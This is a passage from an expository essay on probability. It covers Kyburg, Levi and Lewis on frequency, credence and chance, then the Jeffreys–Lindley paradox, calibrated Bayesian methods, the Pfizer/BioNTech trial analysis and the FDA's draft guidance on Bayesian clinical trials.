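None of these rules explains why a frequency should determine a degree of belief. Kyburg gives a reason in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013), which he wrote in the early 1990s. Among all the possible situations in which the statistical premises are true and the patient belongs to the class, the proportion in which she lives must lie within the same limits as the known frequency. This is a theorem, but it supports a degree of belief only if every situation counts equally, much as Carnap's proof for balls in an urn needed equal weights for rearrangements. Kyburg's system therefore combines facts about frequencies with a logical step of the kind Carnap defended, and takes that step as given.

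The frequencies have to come from samples, and Kyburg's *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* explains why this looks circular. Direct inference needs premises about whole populations, and getting them seemed to require inverse inference, from samples to populations, which ordinarily requires priors. Kyburg's solution resembles Donald Williams's. Direct inference makes it very probable that a large sample matches its population. If that probability is high enough, Kyburg accepts the statement about the population and uses it as a premise.

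Accepting whatever is highly probable leads to a paradox, which Kyburg made famous in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. If that is high enough for acceptance, a person should accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, even though she knows that one will win. Kyburg concluded that someone can reasonably accept each of several statements without accepting their conjunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had used a similar lottery in 1950 to question acting as if very probable statements were certain.

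### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, argued from the 1970s onwards that Kyburg's system conflicts with Bayesian updating. The third row of the table is an example. Before the doctor hears about the early diagnosis, she knows that between 0.30 and 0.90 of patients over 70 with an early diagnosis survive, so that range is her probability that this patient will survive if the diagnosis was early. When she learns that it was early, Bayesian updating requires her to adopt that range, but Kyburg's rule keeps her at 0.38–0.42.

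Levi, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002), gives a more striking case. A ball is drawn from one of two urns, chosen by tossing a fair coin. Heads selects urn A, which holds 90 red balls and 10 blue. Tails selects urn B, which holds one white ball, either 80 or 90 red balls, and enough blue balls to make 100. The frequency of red is between 0.85 and 0.90 over all trials, and between 0.80 and 0.90 over the trials in which the coin lands tails.

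Suppose we learn that the coin has landed tails. The first interval lies inside the second, so by Kyburg's rule the probability of red is still 0.85–0.90. But the lower limit of 0.85 depends on the contents of urn A, and we know the ball is not coming from there. For a white ball, the two frequencies are 0.005 and 0.01. These conflict, so the rule uses the narrower class, and the probability is 0.01. Under this rule, we therefore use the coin result to predict white but not red.

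In another of Levi's cases, urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. One urn is chosen, but nobody knows how. A player who guesses C after drawing a black ball and D after drawing a white one will be right in 90 per cent of trials, whichever urn it is. Now she draws a black ball. Among trials with a black ball, the proportion in which the urn is C could be anything from 0 to 1. That interval contains 0.9, so by Kyburg's rule the probability that the urn is C is 0.9.

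Before the draw, the probability that the urn was C was the whole interval from 0 to 1. After a black ball, Bayes' theorem gives 0.9 if the prior is 1/2, 0.5 if it is 0.1, and about 0.08 if it is 0.01. A person with no opinion about the prior therefore cannot reach 0.9 by updating, and Levi accused Kyburg of promising something for nothing.

Kyburg accepted the conflict and denied that people must always update as Bayesians do. He thought they should use Bayes' theorem where they know the frequencies it requires, as in the room with ten urns, and otherwise rely on the frequencies they have. Levi did not expect his objection to trouble Kyburg, who had already given up the rule about conjunctions.

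Kyburg's answer has some support, because the player's record of 90 per cent is a real frequency. But if the urn is in fact always D, she is right in the 90 per cent of trials in which she draws a white ball and wrong every time she draws a black one. Having just drawn a black ball, she has good reason to care about her record in black-ball trials rather than in all trials. Levi seems to have the better argument on both pairs of urns.

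Levi's own alternative also has a drawback. It allows a person who cannot choose between probability functions to hold a whole set of them and update each one by Bayes' theorem. If the set includes every prior for urn C between 0 and 1, the updated probabilities still run from 0 to 1, even after a hundred black balls. To learn anything, she has to start with a smaller set. Levi thought the choice of set depends on the particular inquiry, and he had no general rule for making it.

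### Lewis's pair: credence and chance

Lewis considered himself a subjectivist, but he thought that science also needs objective probabilities, such as the chance that a tritium atom will decay within a year. He praised Carnap for insisting on two concepts of probability but wrote, "I do not think Carnap chose quite the right two concepts." He replaced degree of confirmation with credence, and long-run frequency with chance, which makes sense for a single event.

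A frequency can differ from a chance. If a coin has a 1/2 chance of heads on each of ten tosses, there is a 1/1,024 chance that all ten will land heads. That would be impossible if the chance were the frequency, because the frequency of heads would then be 1. Lewis thought it no better to define chance as the frequency in an imaginary endless series, because countless different series might have resulted, and none of them is the one that would have.

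Chances also change over time. In Lewis's example, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42 per cent when she enters, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some unlucky turns, and 78 per cent at 11:45. When she reaches the centre at 11:49, the chance becomes 100 per cent and stays there.

Lewis connected credence to chance by a rule that he named the Principal Principle:

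Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

Here Cr is any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief someone could reasonably have before acquiring any evidence. The chance of A is its chance at a particular time, and E is any further evidence admissible at that time. Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A.

Suppose you are certain that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Your credence, or degree of belief, that it will land heads should then also be 1/2. Now suppose you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. This would normally be a reason to doubt that the coin is fair. But if you remain certain that the chance is 1/2, your credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because the record is relevant only as evidence about the chance.

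If you are unsure of the chance, your credence should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how strongly you believe in each. Lewis supposes that you believe to degree 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.50, to degree 0.22 that it is 0.35, and to degree 0.51 that it is 0.80. Your credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. Carnap estimated an unknown frequency by the same kind of sum.

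Now it is afternoon, and a reliable witness tells you that the noon toss was one of ten, nine of which landed heads. You are still certain that each toss had a 1/2 chance of heads just before it happened. Since you have no reason to think the noon toss was more likely than the others to be the one that landed tails, your credence that it landed heads should be 0.9. The report is inadmissible at noon because it gives information about the outcome beyond what its chance provides.

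Lewis had no definition of admissibility, a gap that later writers used in an argument for the principle of indifference. He suggested that information about history up to the time in question is generally admissible, as is information about how chances depend on history. For example, at 11:00 it is admissible that a person would have a 26 per cent chance of reaching the centre if she were at a certain fork at 11:30. Information that her chance at 11:30 will in fact be 26 per cent is inadmissible, because it reveals that she will have bad luck in the first half-hour. Meacham (2010) argues that natural mistakes about admissibility and time have led others to untenable versions of Lewis's principle.

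Relativity makes Lewis's talk of "the chance at noon" harder to understand. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events have happened by noon, and physics gives no reason to prefer one observer's answer. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026) therefore assigns chances to a point in space-time instead of a moment in time. Information is then admissible at that point if some physically possible process could have brought it there. This still serves the purpose of Lewis's rule, which was to exclude information that nobody could yet have.

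Under the Principal Principle, the doctor need not choose between 0.4 and 0.8. Both survival rates are admissible evidence about her patient's own chance of survival, and if she divides her belief equally between a chance of 0.5 and a chance of 0.7, her credence should be 0.6. But the principle does not determine how she should divide her belief, so the reference class problem becomes the problem of what the statistics show about this patient's chance. The patient's chance may also be 0 or 1 already, if the course of the illness is settled. Lewis defended chances between 0 and 1 even for coins, arguing that air resistance depends partly on chance events among molecules, but no doctor could calculate such a chance.

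### How frequencies confirm chances

Because the principle fixes likelihoods, people can learn about chances by counting outcomes. Suppose you believe to degree 0.9 that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5, and to degree 0.1 that it is 0.8, and the tosses are independent. You toss it ten times and get eight heads. The Principal Principle requires your credence in that result, given each hypothesis, to equal the chance that the hypothesis gives it, which is about 0.044 if the coin is fair and 0.302 if it is biased. Bayes' theorem then lowers your credence that the coin is fair from 0.9 to about 0.57, and your credence in heads on the next toss is 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.8, or about 0.63. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, your credence that the coin is fair would be about one in 26 million.

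Without a principle like this, a hypothesis about chance would have no consequences for belief. A person could be certain that the chance of heads is 0.8 and still expect tails, and no run of heads would have to count as evidence for or against her beliefs about chances. Lewis's calculation has the same form as de Finetti's average over values of p, but Lewis treats each value as a hypothesis that may be true of the coin.

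The initial 0.9 and 0.1 do not come from the principle. Lewis required initial credences to obey the rules of probability, leave every possibility open and allow learning from experience, but he knew that these requirements did not determine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how close his initial credences are to Carnap's measures, although Lewis did not work out a theory of them. Lewis joins subjective and objective probability more directly than Carnap did. He assumes that there are chances, that some initial credences are reasonable and others are not, and that reasonable people follow the chances.

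### When a chance rules itself out

Lewis wanted to believe that everything about the world, including its chances, depends on the arrangement of particular facts. He later named this view Humean supervenience, after David Hume. In the simplest version of this view, the chance of heads is the proportion of heads among all the tosses that ever happen. Lewis saw in 1980 that views of this kind conflict with his principle.

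Suppose someone in a world tosses a coin exactly four times, and let T be the theory that the chance of heads is 1/2. On the simple view, T is true only if two of the four tosses land heads. The first toss lands heads and the second lands tails. If T is true, the chance that the last two both land heads is 1/4, so by the Principal Principle someone certain of T should give this future a credence of 1/4. But if both did land heads, three of the four tosses would be heads, so the chance would be 3/4 and T would be false. Anyone certain of T must therefore give this future a credence of 0. Philosophers call such a future undermining because it has some chance of happening according to a theory but would make that theory false.

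Three papers in one 1994 issue of the journal *Mind* offered a repair: one by Michael Thau, one by Lewis, and Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*. Let H be the history so far, and P the chances that T assigns after that history. The amended principle is

Cr(A | H and T) = P(A | T).

In other words, one's degree of belief in A should match the chance of A conditional on T itself. In the four-toss world, the last two tosses can turn out in four ways, each with a chance of 1/4. Only heads–tails and tails–heads are compatible with T, so given T each has a probability of 1/2 and two heads have a probability of 0, which removes the contradiction.

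The amended principle has an odd consequence, however. Suppose that only the first toss has happened, and it landed heads. T then requires exactly one head among the other three tosses, so the credence that the second toss will land heads should be 1/3, although its chance is 1/2, as if the tosses were draws from an urn without replacement. In a world with a million tosses, the credence would be 499,999/999,999, which differs from 1/2 by half a millionth. This makes no practical difference to anyone betting on a coin, but one may wonder whether these quantities are chances if they only approximately fit the principle that Lewis thought captured everything we know about chance.

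Lewis decided that an approximate fit was good enough. Jenann Ismael, in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, calls this fudging the meaning of "chance" and considers it unnecessary. She thinks the problem arises only if people who use a theory of chance must also conditionalize on it, and they need not. Vranas (2002), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, argues that Lewis's original principle can survive even if his reformulation in terms of complete theories of chance cannot. In the four-toss world, the chance of one toss is enough to identify the whole theory, but in a world like ours many theories could assign the same chance to one toss. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, thinks that Lewis misdiagnosed undermining and that his repair fails.

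People who think chances are basic features of the world avoid the problem, because for them T can be true whatever the four tosses do. But they have to accept facts about chance that no arrangement of events explains. In 1980 Lewis had considered a third possibility, that chances depend on history in the same way in every possible world. A perfectly reasonable person who knew all of history up to now could then have only one set of credences, which would have brought Lewis close to Carnap. Lewis found it hard to believe that reasonable people had so little freedom in their credences.

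### Why follow the chances?

Lewis gave his answers about the coin without defending them, and hoped that readers would find them obvious. Defending them by appeal to the long run would assume a rule like his. Someone who buys and sells bets on a fair coin as if the probability of heads were 1/2 will very probably come close to breaking even, while someone who uses 0.7 risks steady losses. But "very probably" here means that the chance is high, and a high chance is a reason to expect something only if one accepts such a rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) accordingly treats betting by the chances in the long run as a special application of Lewis's rule.

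If chances are just actual frequencies, then betting by them must, by arithmetic, succeed over all the tosses combined. But this result applies to the next toss only if one regards it as no different from the others, which is the assumption Carnap needed for his urn.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tried to derive the principle from the aim of having accurate beliefs, in papers of 2012 and 2013. Suppose that someone has a credence of c in heads, and measure her inaccuracy by (1 − c)² if the coin lands heads and by c² if it lands tails. If the chance of heads is 0.8, her expected inaccuracy, weighted by the chances, is

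0.8 × (1 − c)² + 0.2 × c²,

which is lowest when c = 0.8. Now suppose that the chance is either 0.5 or 0.8, she does not know which, and her credence is 0.3. Her expected inaccuracy is 0.29 if the chance is 0.5 and 0.41 if it is 0.8. A credence of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25 in both cases. Pettigrew's 2013 argument extends this to whole sets of credences, including credences about chances. If a set violates the principle, some other set has a lower expected inaccuracy according to every possible assignment of chances.

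The mathematics is sound, but one premise of the argument is very like its conclusion. The argument assumes that a person should avoid credences that do badly when we weight the possible outcomes by their chances. Someone who did not already think chances should guide belief could ask why those weights matter more than her own. Still, Pettigrew shows that a single general requirement about accuracy leads to all the particular demands of the principle, which is more than Lewis had offered.

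Others think the principle needs no justification because it is part of the concept of chance. On this view, a physical quantity that gave nobody any reason to expect anything would not be chance. In 1999 Michael Strevens compared the principle with induction, and doubted that anyone could justify either without assuming something equally in need of support. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall rejects the complaint that people who take chances to be basic cannot explain why the principle holds. He also denies that amending the principle is a serious drawback for people who reduce chances to patterns of events.

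The rule is easier to treat as basic when it mentions only "chance" than when it mentions a particular physical quantity. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe, and each branch has a number called its amplitude. Some defenders of the interpretation say that people should simply match their credences to the squares of the amplitudes. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) objects that this rule makes no sense in most possible worlds, which have no branches or amplitudes, and so is a strange candidate for a basic principle of reason. Symmetries among the branches do not help to justify the rule either. A dartboard's symmetry is no reason to assign probabilities to its parts when nobody is throwing darts at it.

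Lewis's principle avoids this objection because it applies to chance, whatever chance turns out to be. But a physicist who wants to use the principle still has to show that a particular quantity in her theory is a chance, not just call it one.

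## 1980–2026: Combining the two kinds of probability in statistics and medicine

A doctor who explains a positive test result has to get from frequencies to a degree of belief about one patient. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who attend a screening clinic have a certain disease. The test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it (the test's sensitivity) and for 9 per cent of those who don't (its false-positive rate). If the clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of these test positive. Another 891 positive results come from the 9,900 people without it. So only 90 of the 981 people who test positive have the disease, or about 9 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

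0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

All three inputs are frequencies. The output can also be a frequency, the proportion of positive results that come from people with the disease, which the clinic could check by examining everyone who tested positive. But an individual patient either has the disease or doesn't, so when the doctor tells her that the probability is 9 per cent, the number is a degree of belief about a single case. Carnap would call it a probability1, with the three frequencies and her test result as the evidence.

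Applying the clinic's figures to the patient is direct inference, which assumes that the doctor knows nothing else about her that bears on the disease. If she came in with symptoms, and 30 per cent of people with those symptoms have the disease, the same positive result means an 81 per cent probability that she has it. Even this figure assumes that the test works equally well in people with symptoms, so the doctor still faces the reference class problem.

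Statisticians of every school accept the calculation for the clinic, because its prior of 1 per cent is a known frequency. They disagree about hypotheses such as "this particle has no mass", because nobody can look up how often statements like that turn out to be true.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley case

Frequentist statisticians do without priors in such cases and use only the probabilities of data given a hypothesis. They often test a null hypothesis, for example that a treatment has no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less. If it is true, they will wrongly reject it in 5 per cent of studies, which is called a type I error. Bayesian statisticians give the hypothesis itself a prior and a posterior probability.

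The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Jeffreys described the conflict in 1939, and the British statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957. Suppose someone takes 10,000 independent measurements from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an unknown mean μ and a variance of 1. The null hypothesis is that μ = 0, and the average of the measurements is 0.0196. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an average and μ, is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average is therefore z = 1.96 standard errors from 0, and p is 0.05.

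A Bayesian gives the null hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and spreads the other half over possible values of μ in a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. She then needs the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. If the null hypothesis is true, the average of n measurements has a variance of 1/n. If the alternative is true, μ itself varies with a variance of 1, so the average has a variance of 1 + 1/n. Dividing one normal density by the other gives a Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis of

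B = √(n + 1) × exp[−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)].

In this example, B is 100.005 × 0.1465, or about 14.65. The two hypotheses had equal prior probabilities, so the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is 14.65/15.65, or about 0.94. A Bayesian therefore considers the null hypothesis very probable, although a frequentist rejects it.

| Measurements | Average (always 1.96 standard errors from 0) | p-value | Posterior of the null hypothesis |
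|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

This is because the alternative puts nearly all its weight on values of μ between −2 and 2, but very little of it near 0.0196. An average of 0.0196 is rather unlikely if μ is 0, but much less likely if μ could be anywhere in that range. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, explains that for a fixed z, B grows without limit as the sample grows, for almost any prior. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) points out that widening the alternative has a similar effect. A Bayesian therefore cannot express ignorance about μ by making the prior for μ as wide as possible, because no data would then count against the null hypothesis.

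The posterior probability of the null hypothesis depends heavily on the width of the prior under the alternative. It is 0.94 when that prior has a standard deviation of 1, 0.60 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.32 when it is 0.02. Even if the alternative puts all its probability on the observed value, 0.0196, the null hypothesis still has a posterior probability of 0.13. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) reports comparisons of this kind, which critics have used to argue that p-values overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis. This is a fair warning against reading a p-value of 0.05 as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though frequentists never claimed that it was.

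Much of the conflict comes from assigning half the prior probability to a single value of μ. With a flat prior over all values of μ, the probability that μ is below 0 is 0.025, the same as the one-sided p-value. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, says that the sharp null hypothesis usually stands in for a small range of values that make no practical difference. If effects smaller than 0.05 are too small to matter, a flat prior gives a probability above 0.99 that the effect is negligible, and the frequentist 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0 to 0.039, supports the same conclusion. This resolves the conflict in most medical cases, but not when physicists are testing whether a new particle exists.

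*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) describes a way to stop the Bayes factor from depending on the sample size. One way to do this is to set the alternative's standard deviation equal to the standard error, which gives the null hypothesis a probability of 0.35 in every row of the table. But a person's opinion about a particle's mass would then depend on how many measurements she plans to make, which seems hard to justify.

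### Bayesian inference with frequentist checks

I. J. Good, who had answered Ayer about total evidence, proposed a compromise from the 1950s onwards. He calculated a Bayes factor, then treated it as a test statistic and asked how often it would be at least that extreme if the null hypothesis were true. In Lindley's case this gives back the original p-value of 0.05, because the Bayes factor depends on the data only through the size of z. The method is more useful in problems with many categories, where there is no obvious test statistic. Good also suggested adjusting p-values to a standard sample size of 100 by multiplying them by √(n/100). With 10,000 measurements, 0.05 becomes 0.5, which would not normally be taken as evidence of an effect.

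Other statisticians divided the work differently. Little (2011), in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular*, summarizes an approach he set out at greater length in 2006. He was influenced by a 1984 paper by Donald Rubin, who said that a statistician should be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". Little thinks Bayesian methods are best for drawing conclusions once we have a model, meaning a prior and the probabilities of data given each hypothesis. But we never know the true model, and he thinks Bayesian methods are weak at detecting a wrong one. He therefore uses Bayes' theorem within a model and frequencies to test the model.

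The urn with alternating colours, a pattern that c* cannot learn, shows how such a check works. Suppose someone using c* draws twenty balls and the colours alternate perfectly. In 1980 George Box proposed calculating how probable a striking feature of the data is under the model. Here the feature is the number of colour changes, and c* gives perfect alternation a probability of about 1 in 1.9 million. Rubin's version first updates the model on the data and then calculates how often new data from the updated model would have the same feature, which is about once in 730,000 times. Either result gives her good reason to replace c* with a method that takes account of order.

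Little prefers Rubin's version because Box's result can depend strongly on the prior even when the prior hardly affects the posterior. But Rubin's version can miss faults in the model, because it uses the same data to fit the model and then to test it.

A strict subjectivist would object to both checks. Every particular order of twenty balls is very improbable under c*, so improbability alone cannot count against c*. We pick out alternation because we already have a rival explanation in mind, and de Finetti would have told her to give that explanation some weight before the first draw. This is good advice if she thinks of the explanation in time, but nobody can list every pattern in advance, and the checks can still be used when someone notices a pattern late.

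The statistician Philip Dawid found a related difficulty in 1982. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the rules of probability and updates on each day's weather must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. But actual forecasters are sometimes badly calibrated, as they can see from their records. Her model gives poor long-run calibration a probability of zero, so to guard against it she has to step outside the model and compare her forecasts with the observed frequencies.

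### Priors chosen for their error rates

Frequentists usually report an estimate with a confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of its 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true value, whatever that value is. A Bayesian 95 per cent credible interval contains the true value with a posterior probability of 0.95. For the mean of a normal distribution with a flat prior, the two intervals are identical, so either interpretation applies to the same pair of numbers.

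In 2004 Susie Bayarri and James Berger recommended looking for such agreement more widely and judging priors partly by how the resulting methods perform in long-run use. A prior can fail this test. Suppose the standard error is 0.01 and an analyst's prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Her estimate is then always half the observed average, and her 95 per cent interval extends 0.014 to either side of it. Her intervals contain μ in 99 per cent of studies if μ is 0, but in only 41 per cent if μ is 0.03. The average over all values of μ, weighted by her prior, is exactly 95 per cent, which is reassuring only if her prior is a good guide to the values that actually occur.

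*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) recommends frequentist validity for people who use Bayesian methods only for convenience and have no real prior knowledge. If an interval contains μ in 95 per cent of studies for each value of μ, it must also do so in 95 per cent of studies on average, however the values are distributed. The paper therefore gives a computational procedure for adjusting Bayesian results until they have frequentist validity. People who do have prior knowledge benefit less from that knowledge if they use the procedure.

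One can also try to obtain a probability for a hypothesis without a prior, as R. A. Fisher did. In *A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning*, Bickel (2017) gives each confidence interval a probability equal to the rate at which such intervals contain the true value. For the 10,000 measurements, the interval from 0 to 0.039 gets a probability of 0.95. Like Carnap, Bickel treats a hypothesis's probability as an estimate of whether it is true. He proves that no other assignment keeps the worst possible loss as low in a betting game against an opponent who chooses the hypotheses.

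This is direct inference from the record of a method, and that record can mislead about a particular case. Suppose an instrument reads one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal chances. A person takes two readings. If they differ, she takes the value halfway between them, which must be correct. If they agree, she guesses that the true value is one unit lower. Her method is right 75 per cent of the time. But if the readings are 4 and 6, she can be certain that the value is 5, and if both are 4, her guess of 3 has no better than an even chance of being right. So 75 per cent is a poor degree of belief in both cases. Levi had made the same complaint about Kyburg's player with the two urns.

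Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig suggested in 2017 that statisticians stop calling their methods "objective" and "subjective", because people had come to use the words as praise and insult. They proposed replacing "objective" with questions about whether an analysis is transparent and impartial, rests on consensus, and corresponds to observable reality, and "subjective" with questions about whether the analyst is aware of other perspectives and of how much depends on context. These are better questions about a published analysis, since frequentists also make choices that the data don't determine, such as which test to use. They do not replace Carnap's distinction, though, because a doctor whose analysis is fully transparent still has to decide whether 9 per cent is a statement about her clinic or about her patient.

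### Mayo's objection and a Bayesian reply

The American philosopher Deborah Mayo has argued since the 1990s that such mixtures defeat the purpose of frequentist methods. In her view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. A test's severity depends on what the researcher would have done with other results, which is not a factor in Bayes' theorem.

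Her clearest case is a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks good. Suppose he tests at p = 0.05 after each fifth of his planned sample and stops as soon as he can reject the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, he has about a 14 per cent chance of rejecting it at one of the five tests. With no limit on the number of tests, he is certain to reject it eventually. The posterior, however, is the same for the same data whether he tested once or a thousand times. If he uses a flat prior, he can be sure of eventually reporting a 95 per cent credible interval that excludes 0, even if μ is 0.

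Many Bayesians regard this as an advantage. By the likelihood principle, evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so a researcher's reasons for stopping are irrelevant. *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* accordingly proposes monitoring posterior probabilities openly throughout a vaccine trial, with no fixed schedule of analyses, and stopping once the vaccine is sufficiently likely to exceed a target.

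Mayo's kind of reasoning also raises a doubt about Lindley's case. If μ were really 0.02, the Bayesian calculation would still favour the null hypothesis in about 85 per cent of studies with 10,000 measurements. A posterior of 0.94 is therefore no evidence against such a small effect. The Bayesian can reply that the prior gave such small effects hardly any weight, and anyone who takes them seriously should use a different prior. But then the analyst has to know which effects matter before interpreting the result, and error rates are a practical way to discover that a prior gives some of them too little weight.

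Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, replies that the type I error rate is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect, not the probability of making an error. A regulator with a positive result wants to know the chance that there is no effect. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, in trials that detect a working drug 90 per cent of the time and have a type I error rate of 2.5 per cent. About 90 working drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones get positive results, so 20 per cent of the drugs with positive results don't work. If half the drugs tested work, that figure falls to 3 per cent, although the type I error rate is the same.

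Harrell is right about what the regulator wants to know, but his answer depends on the prior. If the prior matches the proportion of drugs that work, at least 95 per cent of the drugs that reach a posterior of 0.95 will work, however often the researchers look at the data. If the prior is too optimistic, a much smaller share of those drugs may work. The type I error rate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about how many drugs work, which is why regulators have been reluctant to give it up.

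### A vaccine trial with a Bayesian analysis

Pfizer and BioNTech used both kinds of probability in the 2020 trial of their Covid-19 vaccine. They randomly assigned more than 40,000 people to the vaccine or a placebo, in groups of almost equal size, and counted cases of the disease. Vaccine efficacy, VE, is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents. The analysis used a related quantity, θ, the proportion of all cases that occur among vaccinated people:

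θ = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE).

If the vaccine does nothing, θ is 1/2. If it prevents 30 per cent of cases, there are 0.7 cases in the vaccine group for each case in the placebo group, so θ is 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41.

*A look at Biontech/Pfizer's Bayesian analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial* quotes the study plan, in which the prior for θ, the probability that a case is in the vaccine group, was a beta distribution with parameters 0.700102 and 1. Its mean corresponds to an efficacy of 30 per cent. The companies called this pessimistic, but they chose a prior with little weight, equivalent to less than two cases of the disease. After s cases, s1 of them among vaccinated people, the probability that the next case is in the vaccine group is (s1 + 0.70)/(s + 1.70). This has the form of Carnap's last formula, with λ = 1.70 and γ = 0.41, and λ is within the range that Carnap recommended.

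The companies would declare success if the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded 30 per cent was high enough. They used a frequentist calculation to set the threshold, so that a vaccine with an efficacy of exactly 30 per cent would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding across all the analyses. The threshold for the final analysis was 0.986, which allowed no more than 53 of the planned 164 cases to be in the vaccine group. If the true efficacy were 30 per cent, the chance of so few cases in that group would be a little over 1 per cent, which left room within the 2.5 per cent limit for the chance of success at an earlier analysis.

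The result was far beyond the threshold. *New, Shorter Small‐Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy* lists 8 cases among 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 among 17,511 placebo recipients as of November 2020. The posterior probability of an efficacy above 30 per cent was over 0.9999. The estimated efficacy was about 95 per cent, with a credible interval of 90.3 to 97.6. A standard frequentist method gives an interval of 90.0 to 97.9.

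The prior made almost no difference to this result. An analyst with much stronger doubts, equivalent to 100 imaginary cases divided 41 to 59 between the groups, would have estimated an efficacy of about 78 per cent. The statistician Stephen Senn admired the trial but reached a "rather cynical" conclusion about how the companies had chosen the prior's parameters (Senn 2021). Rounding 7/17 to 0.4118 and then solving for the parameter gives 0.700102, so the six digits are not a measure of anyone's belief. Gasparini (2024), in *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, disagreed with Senn about the choice of prior and the final analysis.

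Ji and Yuan (2021), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, complained that the published report labelled its credible intervals as confidence intervals and did not present the posterior probabilities as main results. The mislabelling did little harm, because the intervals are so similar. It is also understandable, since the trial used the posterior as a test statistic with a threshold that depends on error rates, much as Good had proposed using a Bayes factor.

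In a trial of convalescent plasma for hospital patients with Covid-19, researchers went further and chose the prior itself to control the error rate. *Efficacy and Safety of COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma in Hospitalized Patients* reports that they monitored the posterior continuously, with no maximum sample size. Their stated reason for using a sceptical prior, centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 0.354, was to keep the type I error rate below 5 per cent, and they confirmed the rate by simulation. If that standard deviation refers to the log odds ratio, as is usual, the prior gave a 95 per cent probability that the treatment would at most double or halve the odds of a worse outcome, which a doctor might well have believed.

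### The FDA's position

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, published draft guidance titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It deals mainly with trials whose primary conclusion is Bayesian. The FDA invited comments until 13 March. The draft does not bind companies or the agency, and neither would a final version. In the FDA's press release, commissioner Marty Makary presented Bayesian methods as a way to make drug development cheaper and faster.

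A Bayesian trial usually counts as a success if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability. The FDA accepts more than one way to choose a and c. A company can calibrate them so that the type I error rate is no more than 2.5 per cent, as Pfizer and BioNTech did. The agency considers this suitable for complex designs that bring in no outside information. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the company and the agency can instead interpret the posterior directly. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 0.98, for example, they have to decide whether a 0.02 probability that it does not work is low enough. A third option is to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

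When researchers interpret a trial's posterior directly, the agency suggests simulating many trials and calculating how often the drug works in those that succeed, which is the quantity Harrell wanted. It compares this to the predictive value of a diagnostic test, such as the 9 per cent that the doctor calculated for her clinic. The simulations need a prior too, and the agency advises trying several, including pessimistic ones, because the answer may be wrong if the prior used in the analysis is wrong.

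The FDA had already approved a treatment, Rebyota, on this kind of evidence in 2022. Rebyota prevents repeated infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial (the large trial that usually precedes approval) included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial.

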